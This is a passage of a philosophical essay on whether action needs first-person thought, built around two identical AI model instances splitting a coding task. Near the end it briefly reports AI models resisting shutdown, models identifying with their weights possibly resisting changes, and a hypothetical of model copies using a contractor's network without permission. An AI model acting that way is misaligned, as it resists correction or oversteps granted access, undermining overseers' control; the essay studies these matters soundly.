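Their example is a baseball player who runs to catch a high ball. Let α be the angle at which he sees the ball above the horizon. To catch it, he must run so that tan α changes at a constant rate. This is the rate of change seen by someone already standing where the ball will land. If we ignore air resistance and the person's height, tan α = gt/(2v) for that person after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and v is the ball's horizontal speed, so tan α increases at the constant rate g/(2v).

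Few players have any beliefs about the rate of change of a tangent. Cappelen and Dever add that no hidden system in the player's head has to represent it either. Something in his body, such as the way his visual system presents the ball, only has to make his running sensitive to it. Similarly, an agent's location affects what it must do to reach something, but the agent need not represent that location.

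This casts doubt on the first step of Prosser's regress, that an agent must represent some relation to an object in order to act on it. But the player's success still depends on an angle measured from where he is standing. A teammate elsewhere sees the ball at another angle and has to run differently. The example shows that an agent can do without beliefs about its own position, though it may still need input that depends on that position. Two instances with the same weights will need their inputs to differ in some such way unless their surroundings provide another difference.

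Cappelen and Dever also suggest that people often act impersonally. Twitching a finger takes no plan and no thought about where the finger is. An experienced driver whose car skids may correct its course directly, without first intending to turn the wheel or tense her arms. They call their suggestion an armchair suspicion. They think whether humans use first-person states when they act is an empirical question that philosophical reflection can't settle.

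### Two names for one thing

If impersonal thoughts can be enough, we still need to explain why replacing "I" with "John Perry" spoils the explanation of what the messy shopper did. Sceptics answer that replacing one name with another often does the same. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* points out, Istanbul is Constantinople and straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople does too. But an explanation of why Lois Lane looks for Superman may fail if we replace "Superman" with "Clark Kent".

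On this view, Perry's case is an ordinary puzzle about two names for one thing, where one of the "names" is "I". Morgan (2023) compares first-person thoughts to "mammals native to Wyoming or France". These animals share important features, such as warm blood, but only because all mammals have them, so the category is not a natural one. Likewise, the features that first-person thoughts share may just be features that all thoughts share.

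The philosopher Ofra Magidor defends a view of this kind in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015). She rejects the idea that self-locating attitudes are a special kind that requires changes to otherwise adequate accounts of belief. Her main target is Lewis's argument that these attitudes require contents to be sets of centered worlds instead of sets of ordinary possible worlds. She therefore argues against what Stokke calls "Exceptionalism", the claim that first-person thoughts call for a new theory of attitudes. As Ninan pointed out, whether action requires such thoughts is a separate question. Every action might require a first-person thought, and the ordinary theory of names might still be able to describe that thought.

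The comparison with names works best for an instance that has the plan but does not know its number. It can think of itself both as "the instance reading this text" and as "instance 2" without knowing that these are the same instance, much as Lois Lane doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. Torre and Weber would answer that more impersonal facts help it only if it can already tell which description is its own. But once both instances know their numbers, neither is ignorant of anything, so failing to recognize that two names refer to the same instance can no longer explain why instance 1 leaves the tests alone.

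When everyone involved knows who they are, Magidor explains differences in action by appealing to the agents' bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her remark that "Jack lifts Jack's legs to run while Jill lifts Jill's legs to run". On her view, people with all the same beliefs can act differently because of "hard-wired, physiological constraints". This is essentially the same explanation as the Action Inventory Model, so her view depends on that explanation in these cases.

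### The replies to Torre, Ninan and Bermúdez

Torre had objected that an action can be in someone's inventory without her knowing it, as when a wireless link lets Susan make David roll. Cappelen and Dever agree that such cases are possible. They think the objection relies on the principle that an agent can perform an action only if she believes she can, and they argue that this principle is false. An ultramarathon runner may be certain that she can't finish and still keep running until she does. A philosopher who rejects all talk of what is possible won't believe that she can run, but she can still go running.

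They then change Torre's example so that David also does not believe he can stop, drop and roll. They claim that David and Susan now share every attitude, including first-person ones, and that David still rolls while Susan calls for help. If so, the theory with first-person contents can't explain the difference in behavior either, so that difference is no reason to accept such contents.

But in the new example, David still believes "my trousers are on fire" and Susan still believes "his trousers are on fire", which was the difference Torre began with. Cappelen and Dever have removed only a difference in beliefs about ability. If they also removed David's belief that the trousers are his own, it would be much less obvious that he would roll.

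They suggest that habit might make the difference. Babies discover some of their abilities by flailing about, and success makes them more likely to try similar things, whether or not they form beliefs about what they can do. Susan doesn't use the wireless link because it never occurs to her to do so. Her not using it would be stranger if she had used it every day for years. This explanation is plausible for David and Susan, who have different histories. But whatever habits a model acquires in training are in its weights, which instances 1 and 2 share, so any difference in habit between them would have to come from their contexts.

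Cappelen and Dever have another reply that concedes more to Torre. They argue that even if, for every action, a second agent with the same impersonal attitudes could act differently, this would show only that one of the two actions in each pair involves a first-person content. For example, every copy might write the parser unless it believes "I am instance 2". Instance 2 would then need a first-person belief to take its role, but instance 1 would not.

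Ninan's objection was that the inventory explains why only David can perform "David rolls", but not why only David rolls, since Susan can roll too. Cappelen and Dever reply that there are many ways to sort actions into types, and nobody should expect sameness of attitudes to guarantee sameness of type for all of them. Two people with the same beliefs and desires need not both perform actions of the type "action performed by David", or both do something dangerous, since only one of them may be in a dangerous place. The two sides expect sameness at different points:

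- **Ninan:** if two agents have the same beliefs and desires, and A makes it the case that A runs away, B will make it the case that B runs away.
- **Cappelen and Dever:** if two agents have the same beliefs, desires *and available actions*, and A makes it the case that A runs away, B will make it the case that A runs away.

They think their generalization is enough for ordinary explanations of what people do, but it covers only agents with the same available actions. David's inventory contains "David rolls" and Susan's contains "Susan rolls", so they have the same available actions only if each can make the other move. Very few pairs of people meet this condition, so for most pairs the generalization makes no prediction about whether they will act alike.

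In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever accept something closer to Ninan's pattern. If people's attitudes match once we leave the agent out of their contents, their actions will match once we leave the agent out of those too. Suppose François believes that François is in danger, and Anais believes that Anais is in danger. Without the names, both beliefs become "... is in danger", and both people duck. Lewis groups them in much the same way, since he has each self-ascribe the property of being in danger. The two methods give different results for someone who doesn't know who he is. Suppose Perry had forgotten his own name and then heard that John Perry was making a mess. Without the name, his belief would match that of a shopper who knows his own sack is torn, but it would not lead him to stop and straighten the sack in his cart.

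José Luis Bermúdez argues for the Impersonal Incompleteness Claim from three premises:

1. A set of attitudes does not correctly reconstruct an agent's reasoning if some agent could have all of them and not act.
2. An agent who has all the attitudes in an impersonal explanation will not act if she believes that she is not the person they refer to.
3. For any impersonal explanation, an agent could have all the attitudes in it and believe this.

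Cappelen and Dever answer that premise 2 ignores explanations such as Herman's, where the attitudes don't refer to the agent. They also reject premise 1. Alex wants a drink and believes there is water in the glass, so she picks it up. She would not have done so if someone had tied her to her chair, or if she had believed that picking it up would lead to the torture of everyone on earth. Her belief and desire still explain what she did, because explanations of action assume normal conditions. If the torture case made the explanation incomplete, every explanation of an action would have to include a belief about torture. They regard mistakes about who one is as abnormal in the same way.

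When copies share a plan, however, it is normal for one of them to believe, correctly, that it is not the agent in the explanation. Instance 1 has every impersonal attitude that should explain why instance 2 writes the tests, and it correctly believes that it is not instance 2. The same is true of Anais and François. Cappelen and Dever would have to say that other things are not equal because "instance 2 writes the tests" is not in instance 1's inventory, so this reply also depends on the model.

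Bermúdez also asks why someone would go to collect a raffle prize if it had never occurred to her that she might have won. They answer that Alex doesn't have to consider whether lifting the glass will cause torture, and that people likewise use their limbs without asking whose they are. This is more convincing about limbs than about raffles, because every ticket holder hears the same winning number, but normally only the winner collects the prize. Something must therefore connect that number to one person.

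The connection could be a name that is not an indexical. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that each person's thoughts include an "active self-name", a name for someone whom the thinker knows how to move directly. It refers to the same person whatever the context, so it is not an indexical, even if the thinker expresses it in speech as "I". Morgan uses this idea against Bermúdez. If "François" is such a name in François's own thinking, it is doubtful that he could coherently believe he is not François. But Morgan thinks an argument like Bermúdez's succeeds for time, because no name could plausibly do what thinking "now" does. A name can refer to the same person for life, but "now" refers to a different moment each time.

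### Whether the intention itself must be about oneself

Gjelsvik, in *Indexicals*, argues that Cappelen and Dever looked for the first person in the wrong place. On his view, doing something intentionally is relating to a proposition by making it true, just as knowing something is a way of taking a proposition to be true. An intentional action can also be the conclusion of reasoning. In his example, a driver is making it true that he is driving to Stockholm. He knows that if he is driving to Stockholm, he turns left at a certain crossing, and that this is the crossing. He concludes by making it true that he is turning left.

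Someone can fail to make a proposition true without having any false belief. For example, she might know which lift button to press but press the wrong one. Gjelsvik points out that only the agent can make this sort of mistake, and only in her own attempt. He infers that the proposition she tries to make true must represent the action as her own, leaving no doubt about who is to do it. "Rolf is driving to Stockholm" is not enough, because a driver called Rolf might not know that he is Rolf, and then he could not intentionally make it true that Rolf is driving. The proposition must therefore contain "I", or "we" if the agent is a group.

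This argument doesn't depend on comparing two agents, so the inventory doesn't answer it. But it may prove less than Gjelsvik wants. The encyclopedia notes that even if "François ducks" is the wrong content for an intention, the right content need not be "I duck". It could simply be "to duck", with no subject. Such an intention leaves no room for doubt about who is to act, because it mentions nobody. If instance 2's intention is simply to write the tests, Gjelsvik would need a further argument that it contains an "I". Defenders of the impersonal view would still have to explain why instance 2 has that intention and instance 1 doesn't, when both began with the same plan.

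### Copies with different tools and copies with the same tools

Suppose instance 1 has permission to change only the parser file and instance 2 only the test file. Both intend that instance 1 write the parser and that instance 2 write the tests. Each instance tries to do both tasks, and the system blocks any change that instance isn't permitted to make. Both files get written, and neither instance has to work out which one it is. Cappelen and Dever describe a similar agent, a minor goddess called Semiramis, whose intentions come true only within certain limits. She can optimistically intend whatever she likes, and sometimes she succeeds.

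In this arrangement, the names in the plan don't determine which instance does which job. If an administrator swapped the permissions by mistake, instance 1 would write the tests and instance 2 the parser, the reverse of what the plan assigns. The program would still work. But the instances' attitudes would not explain who did which job, because those attitudes would be the same however the administrator had set the permissions.

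Now suppose that both instances have permission to change both files. Their inventories then differ only in the trivial sense that instance 2 alone can perform "instance 2 writes the tests" by writing tests itself. This difference doesn't explain why the intention that instance 2 write the tests leads instance 2 to type tests and instance 1 to type something else. For François and Anais, the explanation might be that "François" is an active self-name in his brain and not in hers. The weights of the two instances cannot differ in this way. If training had made the model's own name an active self-name, a plan that assigned the tests to that name would lead every copy to write them.

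The difference must therefore come from something other than the weights, such as a line in one instance's context or a surrounding program that treats the two instances differently. Cappelen and Dever's examples allow for this. In one, two executives both order "win the race!", but one's assistant can only make him run and the other's can only make him skip. The executives act differently without knowing anything about what they can do, because different mechanisms carry out their orders.

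It is still unclear whether the inventory is a list that the agent represents or only a fact about what its intentions can cause. Cappelen and Dever's original wording suggests a list, since the agent *notices* a match, but their later examples suggest a causal fact. For example, Semiramis might have learned her limits through painful shocks that left her no longer inclined to intend things she can't do, without giving her any beliefs about what those things are.

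An experiment can show whether an instance relies on a represented list of its tools or needs only a causal connection to them. Developers commonly give a model written descriptions of the tools it can use. Suppose they delete the description of the tool for editing the test file but leave the tool working. If instance 2 stops using the tool, it was relying on the list. If it keeps using the tool, the causal connection was enough.

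If the inventory is a represented list, it matters how the instances receive it. A shared document might list the tools of instance 1 and instance 2 under separate headings. Each instance would then have to know which heading applied to it, and the problem the inventory was meant to solve would return. An instance that saw only its own list could use the tools on it without knowing which instance it was, but someone would have to send each list to the right instance.

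If the inventory is only a causal fact, it has to consist of the actions that follow when an instance forms the corresponding intentions. It can't consist of everything the instance is able to do, because Susan's case shows that an ability can go unused. Saying that an intention leads to action when it matches the inventory then only means that it leads to action when it is connected to an action. This is enough for Cappelen and Dever, who only need such an agent to be possible. But it doesn't explain how two copies with the same weights and tools come to have different connections between the same intentions and what they type.

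## The case that the copies act as one agent or as a "we"

The arguments so far concern what instance 2 has to think before it writes the tests. The thoughts that matter may instead be about the pair, or even belong to it. On the plural view, each instance thinks only about what "we" are doing and never has to know which of the two it is. On the single-agent view, instances 1 and 2 are parts of one agent, like a person's two hands. Either way, a single set of beliefs and goals could lead to two different acts, because the pair can act through two instances.

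### Thinking "we" instead of "I"

Perry and Lewis argued that impersonal premises never lead to an indexical conclusion. But "we" is an indexical too, so their argument leaves open which indexical an agent needs. Roelofs argues in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* that suitably related agents could do everything a rational agent must do while knowing only things they would express with "we".

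The main example is a couple, Alfie and Bettie, who live about a hundred years from now. They want to become so closely connected that each thinks only of "we the pair" and regards their two bodies roughly as other people regard their two arms. Roelofs calls agents who don't rely on "I" *selfless*. A group agent is *seamless* if it works without any knowledge that its members are separate agents. Alfie and Bettie may still know that they have two bodies, just as people know that they have two arms without thinking of each arm as an agent.

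Roelofs argues that someone could think "we" without already thinking "I", even if "we" means "I and some others", because people can learn a concept without learning its definition. A child can use "I" before having any concept of a thought, although the definition of "I", if it has one, is probably something like "the thinker of this thought". Someone might similarly learn "we" by acting in groups. Roelofs also leaves open whether every agent needs some primitive awareness of itself below the level of concepts, so the argument is compatible with Prosser's regress.

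Philosophers have thought that knowledge involving "I" is necessary for four purposes:

- doing something intentionally, which seems to require knowing that one is doing it
- connecting impersonal knowledge with action
- understanding one's own reasoning
- knowing which reasons for action one has

Roelofs thinks "we" can serve the first of these purposes without any special relation between the agents. If we ask Alfie why he is doing something and he replies that he didn't know he was doing it, we normally stop asking for his reason. But he might reply that he didn't know whether he or Bettie was doing it, but that whichever of them it was, they were doing it to save money. He has then given a reason, so the action was intentional. The other three purposes do require special relations between the agents, and Roelofs describes four such relations.

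### Whether instances are related in these ways

The first relation connects knowledge with action. Suppose Bettie concludes "let's take off these trousers, because they are on fire", but Alfie is wearing them. She can't ask Alfie to do it, because she doesn't know that she isn't Alfie. Her conclusion would be useless unless it moved his body directly. Roelofs calls Alfie *motor vulnerable* to Bettie if she can produce, as basic actions, some of the events that he can produce as basic actions. A basic action is one that an agent performs without first deliberating about how to do it. Neural implants could make Alfie and Bettie motor vulnerable to each other.

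Instances of a model already have part of this relation. If instances 1 and 2 can both edit the test file, changing it can be a basic action for either. But instance 1 can't directly produce instance 2's text. It can send a message, which instance 2 reads and may ignore. A developer could have a program insert instance 1's words into instance 2's output, so that instance 2 continues from them as if it had written them.

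However, motor vulnerability prevents the failure that concerns Roelofs, in which a conclusion produces no action because the wrong person reached it. The copies risk a different failure. Two instances with the same tools can both conclude "we should write the tests" and both act on it, producing two sets of tests and no parser.

Two further relations concern reasoning. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that a thinker who understands reasoning has to distinguish beliefs that it must correct at once from beliefs that it can change only by taking some further step. If I notice a mistake in my own thinking, I simply change my mind, but I have to persuade you to change yours. "I" normally marks this difference. Roelofs thinks "we" could mark it instead if agents had the following relations:

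- *Evidential unity*: each is automatically aware of at least the gist of the other's evidence. Two detectives who send each other summaries don't qualify, because each has to decide to send them.
- *Cognitive vulnerability*: each can change the other's beliefs as a basic action, without the other first having to perceive anything. The change must still appeal to reason, so that the new belief lasts only while the other is satisfied with the support for it.

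Two instances share whatever training put into their weights, but they lack evidential unity about anything they have read since, because what one reads is not automatically available to the other. They would have evidential unity if a surrounding program regularly added a summary of each context to the other. Such summaries would help them agree, but if the program copied everything, the two contexts would contain less and less to distinguish the instances.

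It is harder to say whether instances are cognitively vulnerable. Suppose they share a memory, and instance 1 corrects an entry that instance 2 later relies on. Instance 2 has changed its belief without anyone persuading it. But a language model receives both memories and messages as text in its context, so it is unclear whether instance 2 has perceived something or remembered it. If instance 2 accepts every entry without checking, instance 1 could give it false beliefs as easily as true ones, and Roelofs's condition about reasons would not hold.

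The last relation, *moral unity*, matters if people have reasons that concern themselves, such as a special reason to look after their own wellbeing or keep their own promises. Alfie and Bettie wouldn't need to know whose wellbeing was at stake if each had equally strong reasons to care about both. They would also have to agree to waive the moral protections that each normally has against the other. Roelofs notes that if classical utilitarianism is true, perhaps everyone is already morally unified. This is the easiest of the four relations for copies of a model to have. If each instance's only goal is a working program, neither has interests of its own to protect, though a copy with a goal about itself would have them.

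People could establish moral unity by making promises to each other, but a promise seems to require knowing who is making it. Roelofs imagines two AIs, Alphex and Betex, neither of which knows which one it is. Alphex wants Betex to honour promises Alphex makes on Betex's behalf. Each promises the other that if it is Betex, it will honour them. Alphex's promise is empty because Alphex isn't Betex, and Betex's may be weaker because Betex can't tell whether its own promise is the empty one. Roelofs thinks Betex's promise would still have some force, and that repeated rounds of promises could gradually establish a full commitment.

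Two identical copies can make such conditional promises, since both make the same one. They could also resolve that whichever of them is instance 2 will write the tests. But neither could act on this until something identified one of them as instance 2.

The nearest real case Roelofs discusses is people whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of their brain. Some philosophers believe such a person has two minds. If so, each mind seems to know only about the patient as a whole, and the two usually coordinate through subtle cues from the body and surroundings. In carefully controlled experiments, this coordination can fail, and the person may do something without knowing why. Even if this is plural self-knowledge, the two minds depend on cues reaching each of them in the right way.

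### Whether two agents would remain

If Alfie and Bettie shared their evidence, reasons and available actions, they might seem to have become one agent with two bodies. Roelofs accepts that they would form a group agent but argues that each of them would still be an agent too.

The philosopher Carol Rovane distinguishes agents by their rational points of view, the sets of thoughts and commitments that each tries to bring into harmony. On this account, Alfie and Bettie seem to have only one point of view and so to be one agent. Roelofs replies that points of view can have smaller points of view as parts. The implants might be slower and less reliable than the connections inside each brain. Alfie might value speed and Bettie certainty, so that they sometimes reached different conclusions from the same evidence and even tried to move the same body in different ways. Treating each brain as an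 agent within the larger one would help explain such conflicts.

Roelofs recognises that people usually apply the word "agent" only to the largest system that qualifies, but this is a convention about the word. Something with all the abilities of an agent keeps them when it becomes part of a larger system. Roelofs also thinks that one utterance of "we" can express two concepts. When Alfie says it, he refers to a group that he belongs to but isn't identical with. The group says it at the same time, through Alfie, and refers to itself, so for the group the word works like "I".

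This reply is fairly strong for instances of a model, because the text and intermediate results within one context are much more closely connected to each other than to anything in another context. This gives each instance a natural boundary. Copies that are exactly alike are a harder case. Roelofs suggests in a footnote that if every part stored the same information, we might begin to wonder whether there were several realisations of one point of view.

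### Reasoning as a team

Roelofs's agents are unlike any existing pair of people. The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed a theory called team reasoning that applies to existing people. In its standard example, a game called Hi-Lo, two people each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ.

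Choosing High is obviously sensible, but it is hard to justify by asking "what should I do?" If the other person chooses High with probability p, choosing High is worth 2p on average and choosing Low is worth 1 − p. High is better only if p is greater than 1/3, and p depends on what the other person expects in turn. If each expects the other to choose Low, neither can gain by switching alone.

A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" and proceeds in three steps:

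1. Consider every combination of actions (s₁, s₂) that the two members could perform.
2. Find the combination (s₁\*, s₂\*) that is best for the team.
3. If you are member i, perform sᵢ\*.

In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both members to choose High. Each can do her part without knowing which member she is, because the two parts, s₁\* and s₂\*, are the same.

With the parser and the tests, two combinations are equally good for the team, so the instances need their shared plan to choose between them. Once the plan has assigned the parser to instance 1 and the tests to instance 2, s₁\* and s₂\* are different actions, and neither instance can carry out step 3 unless something makes its own value of i affect what it does. Asking what "we" should do settles the pair's plan, but not how each instance gets from that plan to its own part.

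Team reasoning may suit copies better than it suits people. Bacharach thought that whether someone sees a problem as one for "me" or for "us" depends on how the situation strikes them, so a team reasoner has to consider that the others may not be reasoning as a team. Two instances with the same weights and similar contexts have good reason to expect each other to reason the same way.

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains acting together without any special kind of "we" reasoning. On his account, two people have a shared intention to paint a house, roughly, if the following conditions hold:

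- Each intends that they paint it.
- Each intends that they do so because of both their intentions and through subplans that mesh, meaning that the two can carry out their subplans together.
- Both know all this, and each knows that the other knows it.

On Bratman's account, two people can share an intention to paint a house before they have settled the details. If one wants to paint it red and the other blue, they have a reason to negotiate because each intends that their subplans mesh. Every intention in the account belongs to one person, who could express it by saying "I intend that we paint the house". Roelofs accordingly mentions Bratman in connection with philosophers who analyse "we" attitudes in terms of "I" attitudes.

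Two copies can share an intention in Bratman's sense and still fail to divide the work. Instances 1 and 2 could both intend that they write the program together through meshing subplans, and each could then adopt the subplan "I write the parser". People who notice such a clash can usually resolve it because they have different preferences or one of them speaks first, but copies may need something else to make them differ.

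### What companies do without thinking about themselves

Team reasoning and Bratman's account are both compatible with only the members of a group being agents. In *Acting Without Me*, Cappelen and Dever argue that a company can also be an agent. They argue that because companies act without having first-person thoughts, action doesn't require such thoughts, which is a new argument against the essential indexical thesis.

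Cappelen and Dever go through several theories of first-person thought to show that companies have no such thoughts. On one theory, a first-person thinker represents things by where they are in relation to itself. But Apple doesn't organise its information around its own location, and may not even have one. On another, first-person thought relates objects to the agent's body. Apple has no body in the normal sense, and what it can control may change all the time. On a third, first-person thoughts come from a special source of knowledge about oneself, such as introspection. Cappelen and Dever reply that Apple could act on information about its own profits even if it had to learn them from the *Wall Street Journal*. A company could even have a policy of never keeping information about itself, and still buy materials cheaply because it wanted its phones to sell.

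Cappelen and Dever point out that people explain, praise and blame what companies do in terms of reasons, as they do with individuals. This counts against critics who may say that companies only do things and don't really act. Cappelen and Dever also think that humans could have turned out to be companies. If we had discovered that a person moves her fingers by sending an order to a "hand division", where tiny employees pull on her tendons, we would still have thought that people act.

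A more serious objection is that a company acts only through its employees, who do have first-person thoughts. As with Stobs's assistants, Cappelen and Dever answer that this gives up the original claim. They also doubt that the parts need such thoughts. The story of the messy shopper persuaded people that Perry himself had acquired a new belief, not that a gnome inside his finger had learned where it was. The person could still act if the gnomes in the hand division were little computers.

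Their argument makes it plausible that the whole can act without thinking about itself, but the same puzzle arises for its parts. Suppose Apple sends a memo to two employees saying that Ann will order the glass and Bob will write the announcement. Both believe it and want the launch to succeed. Like the two hikers in the bear example, Ann and Bob share a belief and a goal but must act differently, and saying that Apple has decided to launch a phone doesn't explain how they do. The gnomes avoid this difficulty only because each works on a different tendon.

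Cappelen and Dever also raise a problem for their own view. The more closely a company's actions resemble a person's, the more reason there seems to be to attribute first-person thoughts to the company. They don't think this follows, but if it did, they would settle for concluding that there is no substantive difference between having such thoughts and lacking them.

### How many agents there are

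The law settles that Apple is one company, but nothing comparable settles whether two instances of a model are one agent. The answer depends on what one counts:

| One agent for each | Instances 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| thread of conversation | two agents |
| coherent bundle of beliefs and desires | one agent if their goals form a single bundle, otherwise two |
| character | one or two, depending on whether one character can take part in several conversations |
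| set of weights | one agent, together with every other running copy |

Chalmers counts each thread as a separate agent, so for him the puzzle concerns two agents. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, doubts that this kind of analysis is useful, at least for determining where the entity a user talks to is physically located.

Counting agents by their weights treats instances like the trunks of Pando, a grove in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks and a single root system. Someone can cut down one trunk and leave the others standing, so it makes sense to count each as a tree, but for other purposes the grove is one organism. The comparison is imperfect because Pando's roots physically connect the trunks, whereas two instances with the same weights may have no connection while they run.

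Counting by characters raises the question of whether a character can be an agent. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* discusses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's claim that an AI companion's character, like the character Frodo Baggins, doesn't correspond to any persisting entity in the world. The essay agrees that no single piece of hardware can be that entity, since none holds all the information about a conversation, but it notes that physical continuity is only one plausible criterion for persisting.

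The case for counting AIs by beliefs and desires comes from law. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine that in 2030 a model makes seventeen copies of itself to improve someone's internet connection. The copies work with several other AIs, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. To deter such behaviour, the law would have to impose consequences on whatever has the relevant goals. Arbel and colleagues therefore look for groups of AI entities that behave as if rationally pursuing a coherent set of goals, whether or not the entities are conscious.

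They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. In one version, Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care what happens to her. Punishing Anna then has no effect on Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. In another version, each is happy as long as *either* of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, which means the law has to treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

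Instances 1 and 2 resemble the second pair of twins if each wants only a working program and doesn't care who writes what. Arbel and colleagues would then have good reason to count them as one agent even though they do different jobs, since entities can behave differently while pursuing the same goal. But even these twins have to coordinate, because their scheme works only if exactly one of them confesses, and their shared desires don't determine which one. This way of counting identifies whom the law should hold responsible, but it doesn't explain how the members divide the work.

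Perhaps a model's own view of what it is should help decide whether its copies count as one agent. *The Artificial Self* argues that this view affects behaviour. A model that identifies with its weights might try to stop anyone from changing them, while one that identifies with a character might try to get its conversations into the training data of later models. Instances that saw themselves as a collective might sacrifice some of their number, as a hive sacrifices bees. The paper reports that telling a model to adopt another of these identities can change its actions as much as giving it different goals does.

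*Models differ in identity propensities* describes a related experiment that tested which identities models prefer. The experimenters compared descriptions of identities with natural boundaries to descriptions that were incoherent, consisted only of instructions, or drew the boundary arbitrarily. They kept length, style and emotional richness roughly constant, and reported that models preferred the coherent and sensible identities. But *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* reports that models whose instructions give them an incoherent identity can prefer to keep it when offered a coherent one. This tendency was weaker, though still present, in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

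Arbel and colleagues also mention a Palisade Research result in which some models resisted being shut down, and did so more often after reading that the computer held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend their self-interested concern to their copies. But the added sentence may just have made the shutdown sound more serious.

These experiments are better evidence about what instances will do than about how many agents there are. If instructions can change which identity a model adopts, then its description of itself does not reveal an already settled fact. But the effect on behaviour could matter for coordination. An instance that regards both instances as itself may be more willing to do a dull job or let the other take the credit, though it would still need to find out which job to do.

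### Getting the plan to the right instance

Suppose the two instances are one agent. It believes that the program needs a parser and tests, and it has decided that instance 1 will write the parser and instance 2 the tests. This belief and decision explain why the agent does both jobs. But if both instances receive only this decision, nothing makes instance 2 the one that writes the tests, and describing them as parts of one agent does not change that.

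Someone who holds the single-agent view can reply that dividing work among the copies is a matter of wiring. When a person opens a jar, one hand holds it and the other turns the lid. The hands do different things because different signals reach them along different nerves, and neither hand first has to find out which hand it is.

Roelofs describes such a case, in which Bettie wonders whether she and her partner Alfie need bread and at first judges that they don't. Alfie's knowledge immediately corrects her judgement. Since Alfie's body is near the shop, she concludes that they should use it to get bread, and her conclusion directly activates the part of Alfie's brain that makes him walk to the bread aisle. Neither of them has to think "I am Alfie", because her conclusion refers to Alfie's body by name and the implants connect it to his legs.

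Developers can build similar connections between instances. A surrounding program could divide the plan and send only "write the tests" to instance 2. Arbel and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for what they call an algorithmic corporation, a company that humans own and AIs run. Anything done in the company's name would need a digital certificate, and an AI manager holding it could grant limited permissions to other AIs. Each of those AIs could then do only certain things on the company's behalf, even if all had the same weights.

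The connection can even work after the parts have acted. In one of Cappelen and Dever's examples, Apple has two possible spokespeople, and a machine in a sealed vault flips a coin each morning to decide which of them speaks for the company. One announces that the iPhone's price will rise, and the other announces that it will fall. The coin determines which price change is Apple's action, even though nobody has seen how it landed. Similarly, each instance could write both a parser and tests, and a program could keep the parser from one and the tests from the other. This requires each instance to have time for both jobs, which it doesn't have in the original example.

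The reply about wiring is a good answer to the claim that each *part* of an agent must know which part it is. But it supports the single-agent view less than it seems to, because the same wiring would work for two separate agents. If a program sends "write the tests" to one instance and "write the parser" to the other, they will do different jobs whether we count them as one agent or two.

The comparison with hands also fits only some arrangements. An instance that is told only to write the tests is much like a hand, which doesn't read a plan to work out its part. But an instance that receives the whole plan, with a job for every copy, has to select one of those jobs before it can start.

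## How one plan gives identical copies different roles

Two instances that both read the whole plan must each pick a different job from it. They can do this only if something differs between them. The three views disagree about whether that is a first-person belief, a difference in what each instance can do, or the wiring of a larger agent. We can work out how much has to differ without settling this disagreement by treating each instance as just a rule that turns inputs into actions.

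Such a rule is a policy f, which gives an action f(X) for every input X an instance might receive. Identical copies have the same policy because they have the same weights, and the weights determine how a model responds to each input. Suppose the pair in the running example earns 10 if they do different jobs and 0 if they do the same job.

### Coins and labels

Two identical instances run the same deterministic policy f, which always gives the same action for the same input. Both receive X, so both do f(X), and the pair earns 0. A cleverer policy doesn't help, and neither does a longer plan, because both instances receive the same additions.

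This is specific to copies. If the pair instead earned 10 for matching jobs, two strangers with no way of favouring one job would find the game as hard as the running example, because swapping the names of the jobs for one player turns either game into the other. For copies that are exactly alike, the matching game is trivial and the running example is hopeless. The games are not equivalent for them because swapping the names for only one player would make the copies different.

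A surrounding program could make that swap. Suppose both instances output "do the first job", and the program then assigns the parser to one and the tests to the other. The pair earns 10, even though both instances had the same input and gave the same output. The impersonal view can appeal to this kind of difference in what an instance's output brings about. The calculations below assume that the same output always leads to the same job, so the difference has to arise earlier.

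Chance alone is not enough to give the two instances different roles. If both see the result of one coin toss, and their policy assigns the parser to heads and the tests to tails, they choose the same task and the pair still earns 0. A traffic light works better than a shared coin because it shows different colours to the two roads.

Private coins do help. If each instance independently writes the parser with probability p, the two do different jobs with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability reaches its maximum of 1/2 at p = 1/2, so the pair then earns 5 on average. No policy can do better unless the instances differ in some other way.

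Language models that sample their output are often in this position. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes a model playing against a copy of itself with the same weights and prompt. The two choose independently but with effectively the same probabilities, which need not be close to 1/2. If a model starts on the parser nine times out of ten, two copies will do different jobs only 18% of the time and earn 1.8 on average.

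A role label is an input that differs between instances and that the plan uses to assign roles. If instance 1 receives the number 1 and instance 2 receives the number 2, the policy "on 1, write the parser; on 2, write the tests" earns 10 every time. Both instances still follow the same policy. The label could also be a name, a folder or a place in a queue, as long as it reaches the instance as input and the policy responds to it. A serial number on the chip would not work if it never affected the model's input.

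Labels matter more as the number of copies grows. With n copies and n jobs, the copies can choose jobs in nⁿ ways, and n! of these cover every job. If each copy picks a job at random, the chance of covering them all is n!/nⁿ. Favouring some jobs over others lowers this chance. If each copy picks job j with probability pⱼ, the chance is n! × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, which is largest when all the probabilities are equal.

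| Copies and jobs | Chance that every job gets done | Average share of jobs done |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 22% | 70% |
| 4 | 9% | 68% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 65% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which falls towards 63% as n grows. So random choice is a poor way to build a program that fails if any piece is missing, but a tolerable way to search a large set of documents, where partial results are still useful.

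### Making labels from random numbers

If each instance has its own source of randomness, the two can do better by communicating before they choose roles. Each draws a random number to use as a label and sends it to the other. The instance with the smaller number writes the parser, and the other writes the tests.

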